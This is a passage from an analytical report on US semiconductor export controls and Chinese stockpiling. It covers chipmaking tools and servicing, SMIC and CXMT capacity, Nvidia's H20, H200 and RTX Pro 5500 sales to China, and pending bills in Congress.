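This number was partly a forecast, because the firm first published it in the fall of 2024. It also depends on which factories count as Huawei's, since many are formally independent. The growth rate implies another $5.7 billion in 2023, or $13 billion over the two years, but the same article says elsewhere that Huawei has bought "over $9B" of tools. Some of those machines aren't for making chips, because Huawei also takes tools apart to copy them.

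According to the House committee's data, SwaySure, PST and SiEn were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. The committee's leaders named all three in a letter to the Commerce Department in October 2024, two months before BIS listed them.

Lam's sales also suggest that some customers bought ahead of the listings. Its revenue from companies that the US government had restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion in fiscal 2023 to $3.7 billion in fiscal 2024. Over the same period, its sales to companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million. The House Select Committee on the CCP suspects that newer companies were buying for the older ones. A rush to buy before being listed would produce the same numbers, as would several new factories that happened to need equipment that year.

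According to CSIS, the memory maker CXMT reportedly began buying equipment for high-bandwidth memory in February 2024, shortly after American commentators had suggested restricting such equipment. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools that year because it expected to be added to the Entity List, though it never was. They don't say how much it spent or how many machines it bought.

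BIS left CXMT off the list in December 2024. CSIS attributes this to the company's value as a customer, and cites an unconfirmed DIGITIMES report that Japan's government argued forcefully against the listing. CXMT could therefore keep buying most tools and had no need to start using up its stockpile.

The December rule did restrict some machines that CXMT needs for stacking memory, regardless of which list the company was on. These include advanced tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between stacked dies. But Patel and colleagues say that CXMT can still get leading-edge tools for this from Japan, and can replace restricted bonding machines with older, slower ones at little extra cost.

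### Spare parts and engineers

A chipmaking tool can run for decades if someone keeps repairing it, and factories making simple chips still use lithography machines from the 1990s. According to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, the machines need regular calibration, replacement parts, software updates and visits from the maker's engineers. TrendForce expects Chinese factories to stock up on spare parts or hire independent repair firms, but doubts that these firms can fully replace the makers' help with the most complex machines.

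Because a wafer has to pass through every step, a shortage of one type of tool can cut a factory's output by more than the average tool life suggests. Suppose a factory loses 10 percent of its etching machines and 20 percent of its scanners each year and can't replace either. After three years it has 73 percent of its etchers but only 51 percent of its scanners, so it can make only about half as many wafers as before, even with etchers to spare.

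A stockpile of tools is worth much more to a factory that still has access to the maker's engineers. A factory that bought 25 percent more scanners than it needed can lose 20 percent of them and still run at full output. Using illustrative loss rates, the extra machines last one year if the factory loses 20 percent a year because nobody can service them properly, and more than four years if good service keeps the loss to 5 percent a year.

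So far, most Chinese factories have had that access. Since October 2022, American engineers have needed a license to service tools at factories making advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan let their companies keep servicing machines in China, including models they are no longer allowed to sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. ASML is reportedly upgrading its repair center in Beijing. It also applied for American licenses to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of these applications when the House committee checked, but most of what ASML ships from the Netherlands doesn't need BIS's approval.

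In September 2025, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a company on the list. The rule threatened to cut more factories off from American parts, but six weeks later BIS suspended it for a year.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill that would press allies to match American tool controls, originally required licenses to service tools at certain Chinese factories and set a policy of denying them. A later version kept the license requirement but dropped the denial policy, according to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. The bill was not yet law at the end of November. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that the Dutch government was trying to have it removed from the annual US defense bill.

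Chinese factories have known since the spring of 2026 that they may lose the toolmakers' help. They can use that time to stockpile filters, lamps and replacement modules, but not service visits by engineers, so the stockpile would probably protect simple machines better than scanners.

### What SMIC and CXMT can make with the tools

SMIC once expected to produce hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometer wafers a month, but in December 2024 CSIS described it as stuck in the low tens of thousands. Patel and colleagues give what they call a conservative estimate of 45,000 wafers a month for 7-nanometer and more advanced chips at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The rules have kept SMIC far below its plans, but by these estimates they haven't stopped its growth.

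About 80 of the 910C's logic dies fit on a wafer, and each 910C uses two. At the 18 percent yield that Epoch AI used as an illustration, SMIC's advanced capacity of 45,000 wafers a month would produce about 650,000 working dies, enough for 324,000 910Cs. Matching Huawei's 2025 pace of about 54,000 910Cs a month would take a sixth of that capacity. SMIC uses much of the rest for phone processors.

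Reaching this capacity doesn't take many scanners. If a scanner averages 150 exposures an hour around the clock, it makes about 108,000 a month. If a 7-nanometer wafer needs 40 exposures, one scanner can handle 2,700 wafers a month, and 17 can handle 45,000. ASML sold China about 250 lithography machines of all kinds in 2024. If SMIC moved five more immersion scanners from its older production lines to its 7-nanometer lines, it could expose another 13,500 advanced wafers a month, provided it had the other tools to process them.

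SemiAnalysis, quoted by CSIS, accuses SMIC of buying machines for its 28-nanometer process and using them to make 7-nanometer chips. Toolmakers can't easily tell whether this is happening, because most tools for 7-nanometer chips also work for 28-nanometer chips. Industry sources also told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others used shell companies to get American equipment.

CXMT has grown much faster. Its capacity rose from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, according to a DIGITIMES report that CSIS cites. Patel and colleagues expected 300,000 by the end of 2025 and forecast production of 490,000 in 2030. The lack of EUV machines hurts a memory maker less than it hurts SMIC. Micron, for example, did not plan to use EUV until 2025. But more machines alone won't fix the low yields that hold back CXMT's high-bandwidth memory.

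## The H20 orders of early 2025

While Chinese factories were still installing these tools, China's internet companies kept buying finished AI chips from Nvidia. From early 2024, the H20 was the main one they could legally import for their data centers. *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings* (Nolan, 2025) cited analysts' estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for around $12 billion.

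### What the H20 was good for

The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's computing power on the measure that the US rules use, but its memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. If a chip holds 60 gigabytes of a model's weights and reads all of them for each new piece of text, an H20 can do this 67 times a second and an H100 only 56 times. The H20 is much slower at training models and processing long prompts, because both take far more arithmetic for each byte fetched.

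According to a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA, the H20 has a tenth of the H100's computing power for training and 20 percent of its capability for inference. The 20 percent figure is plausible for reading prompts but much too low for writing text, where memory speed matters most. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, said in the same article that many large Chinese models were still trained on H100s and H800s bought earlier. Companies wanted H20s mainly to run the finished models.

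That work grew quickly after January 2025, when China's DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. R1 writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, so the chip has to generate a lot of text for each question, which is what the H20 does best. In February, Tencent began building DeepSeek's models into its messaging app, WeChat. Nolan reported that smaller firms in healthcare and education were also buying servers to run the models.

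By late February, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had "significantly increased" their H20 orders, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's H20 chip orders jump as Chinese firms adopt DeepSeek's AI models*, which drew on six people familiar with the matter. The US government was already considering restrictions on the H20, but the sources said DeepSeek was the main reason for the orders.

Nikkei's sources gave a different account after the ban. They said the three companies had started preparing in 2024 for a possible H20 cutoff by Washington, and one executive said every major Chinese tech company had been stockpiling the chip. People tend to remember having more foresight once what they feared has happened, so the February account deserves at least as much weight. But the two motives are compatible, because a company that needed more chips for DeepSeek had good reason to order them quickly if it also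 feared a ban.

### What the companies ordered

Nikkei reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia for about a million H20s as soon as possible, ideally by the end of May 2025. One person briefed on the matter called this roughly a year's supply. Another source valued the rush orders at more than $12 billion.

Other reports gave higher totals. The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge of the transactions, put the orders at at least $16 billion in the first three months of 2025. A Reuters article reprinted by Business Reporter cited two sources who put the total for the year to that point at $18 billion.

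These numbers don't necessarily conflict. Nikkei's figure is for three companies, The Information's is for Chinese companies "including" those three, and Reuters's covers all of Nvidia's H20 orders through mid-April. Some of the chips also cost more than an ordinary H20. Chen's *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says* relayed The Information's finding that many of the orders were for an upgraded version with the memory used in Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

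Nvidia's sales of all products in China came to $17 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. Chinese companies ordered roughly that much in about three months.

### What Nvidia delivered

Nvidia's accounts are much more useful for the H20 than for the A800 and H800, because the company reported H20 revenue separately. It had designed the chip for China, so there is little need to guess from billing addresses where the chips went.

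Nvidia (2025) reported that in the quarter ending April 27, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the April 9 license requirement and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. Dividing each amount by the number of days it covers gives Nvidia's actual and planned shipping rates.

| Period in 2025 | H20 sales | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 to April 8 | $4.6 billion shipped | $64 million |
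| April 9 to April 27 | $2.5 billion blocked | $132 million |
| April 28 to July 27 | about $8 billion lost | $88 million |

The license requirement came just as Nvidia was about to double the pace of its H20 shipments. In March, a notice attributed to the Chinese server maker H3C told customers that the company's H20 stock was nearly gone and that new shipments would come by mid-April, according to Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*. H3C denied issuing the notice, but the mid-April date fits Nvidia's figures well.

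The three amounts add up to $15.1 billion, which makes the reported orders of $16 billion to $18 billion believable. Nvidia evidently expected to deliver most of them by the end of July. But it couldn't have met the date Nikkei's source gave. At the pace in the table, it would have shipped about $10 billion of H20s to all its Chinese customers by the end of May, and the three companies alone wanted more than $12 billion.

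Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and parts that it had bought or promised to buy. Its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) says these commitments were tied to orders received before April 9, so the orders were firm enough for Nvidia to spend billions on them. The company had first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but it reused some of the materials.

The charge measures what the goods cost Nvidia, so they would have sold for more. The blocked and lost sales total $10.5 billion, about twice the original estimate of the charge, which is a plausible ratio for a chip with thin margins. Dylan Patel, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions*, says the H20 costs more to make than an H100 and sells for half the price.

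Buyers had expected a ban at some point, but not when it came. According to heise online's *Nvidia's costs could double due to new US export rules*, Nvidia's managers had met Trump in Florida that month and come away convinced that the H20 was safe, and the company had told its big Chinese customers that their orders wouldn't be affected. The Financial Express reported that Nvidia did not warn at least some of them after the April 9 notice, and major Chinese cloud companies were still expecting deliveries when the news came out on April 15.

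heise online also reported that an H20 usually took more than six months to arrive, so most of the year's orders were still unfilled. If that delay applied to everyone, the chips that Nvidia shipped by April 8 came mainly from orders placed in 2024. Nikkei's source said instead that several billion dollars' worth of the rush orders had shipped. Nvidia may have filled some of those early by using chips it already had in stock.

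### Whether a million chips arrived

Dividing Nvidia's sales by the price per chip gives an estimate of how many chips it sold. The analysts' estimate for 2024 implies a price of $12,000 per H20. Tom's Hardware reported that distributors in China were selling it for roughly 100,000 yuan, or about $13,800. SiliconANGLE (2025) put H20 revenue in 2024 at $12 billion to $15 billion, and the upper figure would mean $15,000 per chip if Nvidia shipped a million.

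| Price per H20 | Shipped by April 8 | Blocked by April 27 | Lost in the next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 380,000 | 210,000 | 670,000 |
| $13,800 | 330,000 | 180,000 | 580,000 |
| $15,000 | 310,000 | 170,000 | 530,000 |

The lowest price is probably closest to what Nvidia received, since distributors add a margin. But some revenue may have come from the upgraded version, which would lower the count.

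These figures leave out most of January, which fell in Nvidia's previous quarter. At its average 2024 pace, Nvidia would have shipped about 80,000 H20s between January 1 and January 26. Chinese customers therefore received roughly 390,000 to 460,000 H20s in 2025 before the cutoff, less than half of what the three largest had asked for.

In a passage about the first-quarter orders, Asia Times reported that at least one million H20s had been delivered before shipments stopped. If $4.6 billion bought a million H20s, each would have cost $4,600, far below any reported price.

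The mistake probably began with retellings of the Nikkei article, which said that the firms had requested a million H20s but received fewer. TechNode (2025) wrote that the three firms had "secured" one million, though it added that it was unclear whether all had arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs* said they had "accumulated" around a million, even though the same passage said the ban cut their supply short. Longport's *Chinese Regulators Question Nvidia Orders But Alibaba And ByteDance Keep Buying* later said they had reportedly stockpiled as many as a million, and combined this with The Information's figure of $16 billion.

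A claim of a million H20s is correct if it includes 2024. An estimated million that year brings the total to about 1.4 million to 1.5 million by April 2025. The 2024 number is less certain than the 2025 one because it comes from analysts. Epoch AI estimates that the H20 made up about 13 percent of Nvidia's AI chip sales from February 2024 to April 2025. That implies roughly $13 billion in H20 sales in the fiscal year to January 2025, close to the analysts' figure. But Epoch AI bases its 2024 estimate on China's share of all Nvidia revenue, so it isn't a separate count of H20s.

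All these H20s together have the computing power of only a little over 200,000 H100s, and they cost about $17.5 billion. The A800s and H800s that reached China in the first nine months of Nvidia's 2023 fiscal calendar had the computing power of 150,000 to 190,000 H100s and cost about $4.7 billion. Chinese companies were therefore paying around three times as much for the same computing power when they bought H20s, although they also got far more memory bandwidth for their money.

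The most extreme claim about a single buyer is in a report by the Chinese business outlet Caijing, relayed by Chen, that ByteDance had stockpiled about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) worth of chips. The article's subheading describes them all as H20s, which would give ByteDance nearly four-fifths of all H20s sold since the chip's launch. That can't be right if Alibaba and Tencent were also large customers. The figure would be more plausible if it included other chips or undelivered orders.

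Caijing also reported that Tencent bought about 2 billion yuan of chips from ByteDance in the first quarter, mostly H20s, and that Alibaba bought some too. At 100,000 yuan per chip, Tencent would have bought about 20,000. ByteDance called the report untrue.

### The forecast that the stock would last a year

Several market analysts told Asia Times in the spring of 2025 that China's stock of H20s would run out in about a year. They must have meant that companies had enough uninstalled chips to keep expanding their data centers for a year.

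Nikkei's source counted a million H20s as a year's supply, or about 83,000 a month. At that rate, the 460,000 chips received in 2025 would have lasted only five and a half months, even if the companies had not yet installed any of them. A year's supply would have required another 540,000 uninstalled chips from 2024.

Some of the chips were probably stockpiled, since the companies had started preparing in 2024. But it is hard to believe that they stockpiled more than half of that year's deliveries when demand for computing was surging. If Caijing was right that Tencent was buying chips from a competitor, Tencent can't have had many to spare.

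The pace of sales suggests a smaller buffer. Nvidia shipped H20s about 1.8 times as fast between January 27 and April 8 as it had on average in 2024. At the 2024 pace, it would have sold $2.6 billion worth in that period, so the increase was worth $2 billion, or about 170,000 chips at $12,000 each. Even if buyers stockpiled all the extra chips and used none to meet the new demand for DeepSeek, the chips would have covered only two more months at Nikkei's rate.

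A supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba told Nikkei that both companies were "very calm" after the ban and still planned to build more data centers that year. They could have been calm even with a small stockpile, because they weren't relying on it alone. Nikkei's sources said companies were looking for Nvidia chips outside China, considering new foreign subsidiaries and working with telecom operators. Alibaba already ran data centers in 13 countries besides mainland China and Hong Kong. Chinese data center operators were also speeding up their tests of Huawei's Ascend chips.

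Lee thought Chinese chips or cloud services could partly replace the H20 for small and midsize models, but he expected companies to have much more trouble running large models.

### Washington's reversal and Beijing's response

The ban lasted about three months, until the US government agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell H20s in China again under license. Nvidia dates the first licenses to August. *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations* (Paoli, 2025) gives July as the start, but the difference hardly matters because Nvidia had sold no H20s to customers in China by the end of its quarter on July 27.

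Nvidia sold some of its H20 stock outside China that quarter, which added $180 million to its results. In May its finance chief, Colette Kress, had said the chip had no market outside China.

The Trump administration wanted 15 percent of the revenue from licensed sales. According to Fortune (2025), Kress said at the end of August that the government had expressed this as an "expectation" but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast for the quarter to October but said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

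The Chinese government was now the larger obstacle to H20 sales. After American lawmakers proposed requiring new features in AI chips, it publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied this, but wrote in its filing that the questions discouraged customers from buying the chip. Liu reported in *Nvidia Orders Halt to H20 Production After China Directive Against Purchases* that the government had told local technology companies to stop buying the H20. A few weeks later, Nvidia told some of its suppliers to suspend work on it.

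Longport reported that Alibaba and ByteDance kept buying despite the regulators' questions. They may well have kept placing orders, but Nvidia's accounts show very few deliveries. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to the *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. Kress said large purchase orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

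Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* puts all H20 revenue under the August licenses at about $60 million in the fiscal year to January 2026. That is enough for about 5,000 chips, and less than Nvidia's average daily H20 sales before the ban. In the next quarter, which ended in April 2026, Nvidia shipped no data-center chips of the H20's generation to China.

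The reversal did not refill the stockpile. It also makes the forecast harder to judge, because weak sales no longer show that buyers had enough chips. Even companies short of H20s would have bought very few while Beijing was telling them to stop.

### After the H20

The year that analysts expected the stockpile to last ended in the spring of 2026. None of the three companies publishes how many H20s it is using or storing, so there is no direct way to tell when the spare chips ran out. Most of the installed chips should still be working. But even if they had met all the demand for running models in April 2025, they would meet only about 16 percent of it by December 2026, assuming demand tripled every year.

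The few signs of shortage, such as Tencent's lack of chips to rent out in late 2025 and the 910C being sold out in August 2026, don't concern the H20 specifically. Both are consistent with the H20s no longer being enough, but companies would also have run short if demand for AI had grown faster than anyone planned.

The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards in China in 2025, 55 percent of the market, according to Tom's Hardware. At most 470,000 of them could have been H20s, because Nvidia's H20 revenue for that calendar year, including an estimate for January, was only about $5.6 billion. If IDC's number is right, the other 1.7 million or more must have been different products. Some may have been gaming and workstation cards, which Nvidia could still ship to China, and some may have been smuggled chips.

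IDC also put Huawei's shipments at around 812,000 and those of T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, at 256,000. How well such chips replaced the missing H20s depends on what a company needed them for. Nvidia's $10.5 billion in blocked and lost sales represents about 875,000 H20s at $12,000 each. Those H20s would have had about as much computing power as 130,000 H100s, and the chips Huawei produced in 2025 had more than four times that much.

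The missing H20s would, however, have provided more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910Cs, at 3.5 million terabytes per second combined. The roughly 650,000 910Cs that Huawei shipped in 2025 provide about 2.1 million, at 3.2 terabytes per second each. Huawei could easily replace the H20s' computing power, but not the fast memory that had made companies want them after DeepSeek's release.

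## H200 chips held in Hong Kong and the RTX Pro orders of 2026

After the H20, the two main Nvidia chips that Chinese internet companies could still try to buy were the H200 and the RTX Pro 5500. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, but buyers need permission from both the American and Chinese governments. The RTX Pro 5500 is a weaker workstation card that stays within the US limits. By November 2026, hundreds of thousands of H200s had reached Hong Kong but gone no further, and Chinese companies had ordered twice as many RTX Pro cards as Nvidia could make in a year.

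### How the H200s came to wait in Hong Kong

The US allowed H200 sales after trade negotiations with China. By May 2026 it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). If all ten had the same limit, they could buy up to a million H200s in total.

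Hardly any H200s were shipped at first. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who runs BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His remark covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026), so Hong Kong can't have held a large legal stock yet.

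By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. It did not want companies to depend more on American technology, and it had already told them to stop buying the H20. In July, The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. For inference, officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first.

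That split protects Chinese chipmakers where their products are most competitive. No Chinese chip yet matches the H200 for training, especially with Nvidia's software. The companies wanted more H200s than this policy allowed because demand for their AI services was growing fast. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* attributed the opening to pressure from ByteDance and concern about American progress in AI.

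ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. But most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 watts including its share of the power for the server and cooling. Running 600,000 of them would take about 840 megawatts, the output of a large power plant.

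On November 6, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. The number came from two people familiar with the matter, and no company or government has confirmed it. One person said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months. If "several" means four to six, they had 40,000 to 60,000 in total, at most a tenth of the number waiting in Hong Kong. Small quantities had also come in through intermediaries.

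A stock of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is surprising but possible. If almost none of them were there in mid-July, an average of about 5,200 arrived each day until the report came out. Nvidia could have supplied them that fast if it had already made most of them, which fits The Jerusalem Post's August headline about half a million chips. The January rule's volume cap is a tighter constraint. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China, so Nvidia could legally send 600,000 H200s there only if it had shipped at least 1.2 million in the United States.

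An H200 has the same computing power as an H100, with larger and faster memory, so the stock equals 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is about two-thirds of Huawei's entire 2026 output, which Epoch AI estimates at 880,000. If Huawei gets no memory for its 950DT this year, the share would be almost four-fifths. The H200s would also provide about three-quarters as much memory bandwidth as all the Ascends. The H200s that several internet companies have already obtained are equivalent to only 5 to 7 percent of Huawei's output.

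### Who owns the chips

Reuters did not identify the owner, but most of the chips probably still belong to Nvidia, its distributors or the companies that build servers. The Jerusalem Post's headline described Nvidia as stuck with them. Nvidia's revenue also supports this. At an assumed $25,000 each, 600,000 H200s would sell for $15 billion, and a completed sale of that size to Chinese customers would be obvious in Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, and its sales of less advanced chips there came to $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

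The revenue figures don't completely rule out Chinese ownership. For example, Nvidia might have billed a server maker in Taiwan, and a Chinese company might have paid that server maker a deposit. The Chinese company would then have a claim on some of the chips, but the sale wouldn't be counted in Nvidia's figures for China.

The H200 chips in Hong Kong are not yet a buffer, because Chinese companies probably haven't bought most of them and can't use them without the Chinese government's approval and data center space to install them. Only the chips already on the mainland clearly count as a buffer.

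The rest could become a buffer if China let them in before the United States tightened its rules again. They have already left the United States, so they are better placed than chips in an American warehouse. But US export rules also cover later transfers, so BIS might still be able to block their shipment from Hong Kong to mainland China. Faisal also reported in early December that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s. If that includes the ones in Hong Kong, Chinese approval alone would no longer be enough to release them.

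### What server prices show

By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remained banned, cost more than 20 million yuan.

The earlier H200 price was already the price of smuggled chips, because the United States still banned the chip in October 2025. The price tripled even after Washington legalized sales. That seems unlikely to have happened if companies had been free to import the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong.

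The tripling may overstate the shortage, though. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) pointed out that the 6 million yuan was a seller's quote and did not confirm that anyone had paid it. It also found a university procurement result from October 21 that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. Eight cards at that price would cost 3.5 million yuan. A server's other parts probably don't cost the remaining 2.5 million yuan, so the quote looks high. Even so, the eight cards alone would cost 1.75 times as much as a complete server did a year earlier.

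Prices may also have risen partly because smugglers charge more when they are more likely to get caught, even if demand hasn't changed. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that by late November, American investigators were looking into whether companies had illegally rerouted chips, and the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms.

Smugglers have nevertheless brought many chips into China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there. If that figure includes power for servers and cooling, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, it would be about 1.1 million chips of the H100's generation, nearly twice the stock in Hong Kong. The count would be lower if many were Blackwells, which use more power each. So prices can be high even though the mainland already has many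 advanced Nvidia chips, because companies want many more.

### The RTX Pro 5500 orders

On October 20, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, for a total of more than $35 billion. Two of its sources said orders from all Chinese customers had passed 6 million cards (BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026).

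Nvidia put the RTX Pro 5500 on its website in September without an announcement. The card has 21,760 processing cores, as many as Nvidia's best gaming card, according to *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026). Its 84 gigabytes of memory are GDDR7, the type used in graphics cards, rather than HBM. Its bandwidth is 1,398 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia was probably trying to stay under a limit of 1,400, though the US government has never published one.

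The US rules also limit the card's computing power. Chips not meant for data centers fall outside the 2023 controls only if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800, about 30 percent of an H100's. The table uses 4,800 as the card's maximum and compares the card with other chips Chinese companies have bought.

| | RTX Pro 5500 | H20 | Ascend 950PR | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100 = 1) | at most 0.30 | 0.15 | about 0.5 | 1 |
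| Memory | 84 GB | 96 GB | 128 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Approximate price | $11,400 | $12,000 | $11,000 | $62,000 (university purchase) |

The RTX Pro 5500 costs about as much as the H20 did but has only a third of the memory bandwidth. If a chip holds 60 gigabytes of a model's weights, the RTX Pro can read them all 23 times a second, compared with 67 times for the H20. The RTX Pro should process long prompts better than the H20. Reuters' sources said the companies plan to use it mainly for inference. Chinese officials want them to buy Chinese chips for that work.

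Huawei's 950PR is better than the RTX Pro 5500 on every listed specification and costs about the same. Companies may prefer the Nvidia card because their software already runs on it. They also can't get enough 950PRs, since Huawei was expected to make only about 750,000 in 2026, an eighth of the number of RTX Pro cards on order.

### How many cards will arrive

Nvidia had told customers to expect samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. On that schedule, Chinese companies would have received at most a few samples by early December.

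One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million of the cards for the whole world in 2027. Another said Nvidia had told partners they might receive 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested. Two sources expected Nvidia to use much of its capacity at TSMC for Rubin, its next data-center platform.

Bloomberg gave an even lower number in early November. It reported that Nvidia would deliver some tens of thousands of cards, or roughly 1 percent of the order, over the next few months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. This doesn't contradict Reuters, whose source gave no time limit.

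Orders had probably barely changed, though Tom's Hardware also wrote that they had risen from $35 billion to $70 billion. The $35 billion covered only three companies, and Reuters had already put orders from all of China at more than 6 million cards, or at least $68 billion at $11,400 each.

| Share of 6 million cards delivered | Cards | H100-equivalents, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60,000 | 18,000 |
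| 5% | 300,000 | 90,000 |
| 10% | 600,000 | 180,000 |
| 100% | 6,000,000 | 1,800,000 |

If Nvidia filled every order, the RTX Pro cards could have twice the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. If it filled 10 percent of the orders, the cards would have less than a third of the computing power of the H200s in Hong Kong.

The 6 million figure is a poor measure of what Chinese companies need. A company that wants 100,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for a million. It also has a reason to over-order because it could probably resell any extra $11,400 cards at a profit. The card's list price is $17,999, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*.

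It is also unclear how many of the orders are binding. Tansun, a technology company listed in Shenzhen, publicly disclosed on October 13 that it had agreed to a smaller purchase of 20,000 cards. It warned investors that shortages or foreign technology restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery (Kwon, 2026, *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*).

### Shortage or fear of a new rule

The buyers seem to have ordered the RTX Pro 5500 mainly because they lacked alternatives. In 2025 they showed little interest in Nvidia's RTX 6000D, which performs about as well. Kwon reported that they thought it too expensive for what it could do, and Stan adds that they were hoping Washington would allow a more powerful chip. By the fall of 2026 that hope had faded and computing power was still scarce. The 6000D was out of production and had doubled in price in China.

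Fear of a new rule isn't needed to explain any of this, and Reuters' sources didn't mention it. But companies did have reason to worry. In July, three months before news of the orders broke, members of Congress added the AI Overwatch Act, a bill to restrict chip sales to China, to the annual defense bill, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Tansun's warning also shows that at least one buyer had export rules in mind.

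But the RTX Pro 5500 would be an odd choice for a company trying to get chips before a rule that might arrive within months. Commercial deliveries don't start until 2027, and the A800 and H800 orders of 2023 had already shown that a new rule can block chips that have been ordered but not delivered. Fear of a ban may have made some orders larger, but the long shortage explains the timing better.

### The bills in Congress

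On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve the plan. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so these measures had a good chance of becoming law.

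The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, which could affect any further H200 sales. A second bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, making them harder to smuggle.

Whether the ban would cover the RTX Pro 5500 depends on how the final text defines a Blackwell-class chip. The card belongs to the Blackwell generation but has less than a third of the H200's computing power. A definition based on generation would ban it, though one based on performance would probably leave it on sale. If the ban covered the card and took effect before deliveries began, it would block all of Nvidia's planned 2027 shipments to China.

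On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely in data centers abroad, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule gives companies that had been renting computing power overseas instead of importing chips a new reason to want chips at home, including the H200s in Hong Kong, though it came too late to explain the October orders.

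## How advance notice and stockpiles changed what the rules achieved

Chinese companies bought ahead of the US rules in two periods. The warning period runs from the first credible public report of a rule to its announcement, and the grace period from the announcement to the day sellers must comply. The government can shorten a grace period by changing a date in the rule. A warning period usually starts with a leak and ends only when officials finish the rule.

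### How much time buyers had

| Rule | Warning period | Grace period | Shipped during warning | Shipped during grace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
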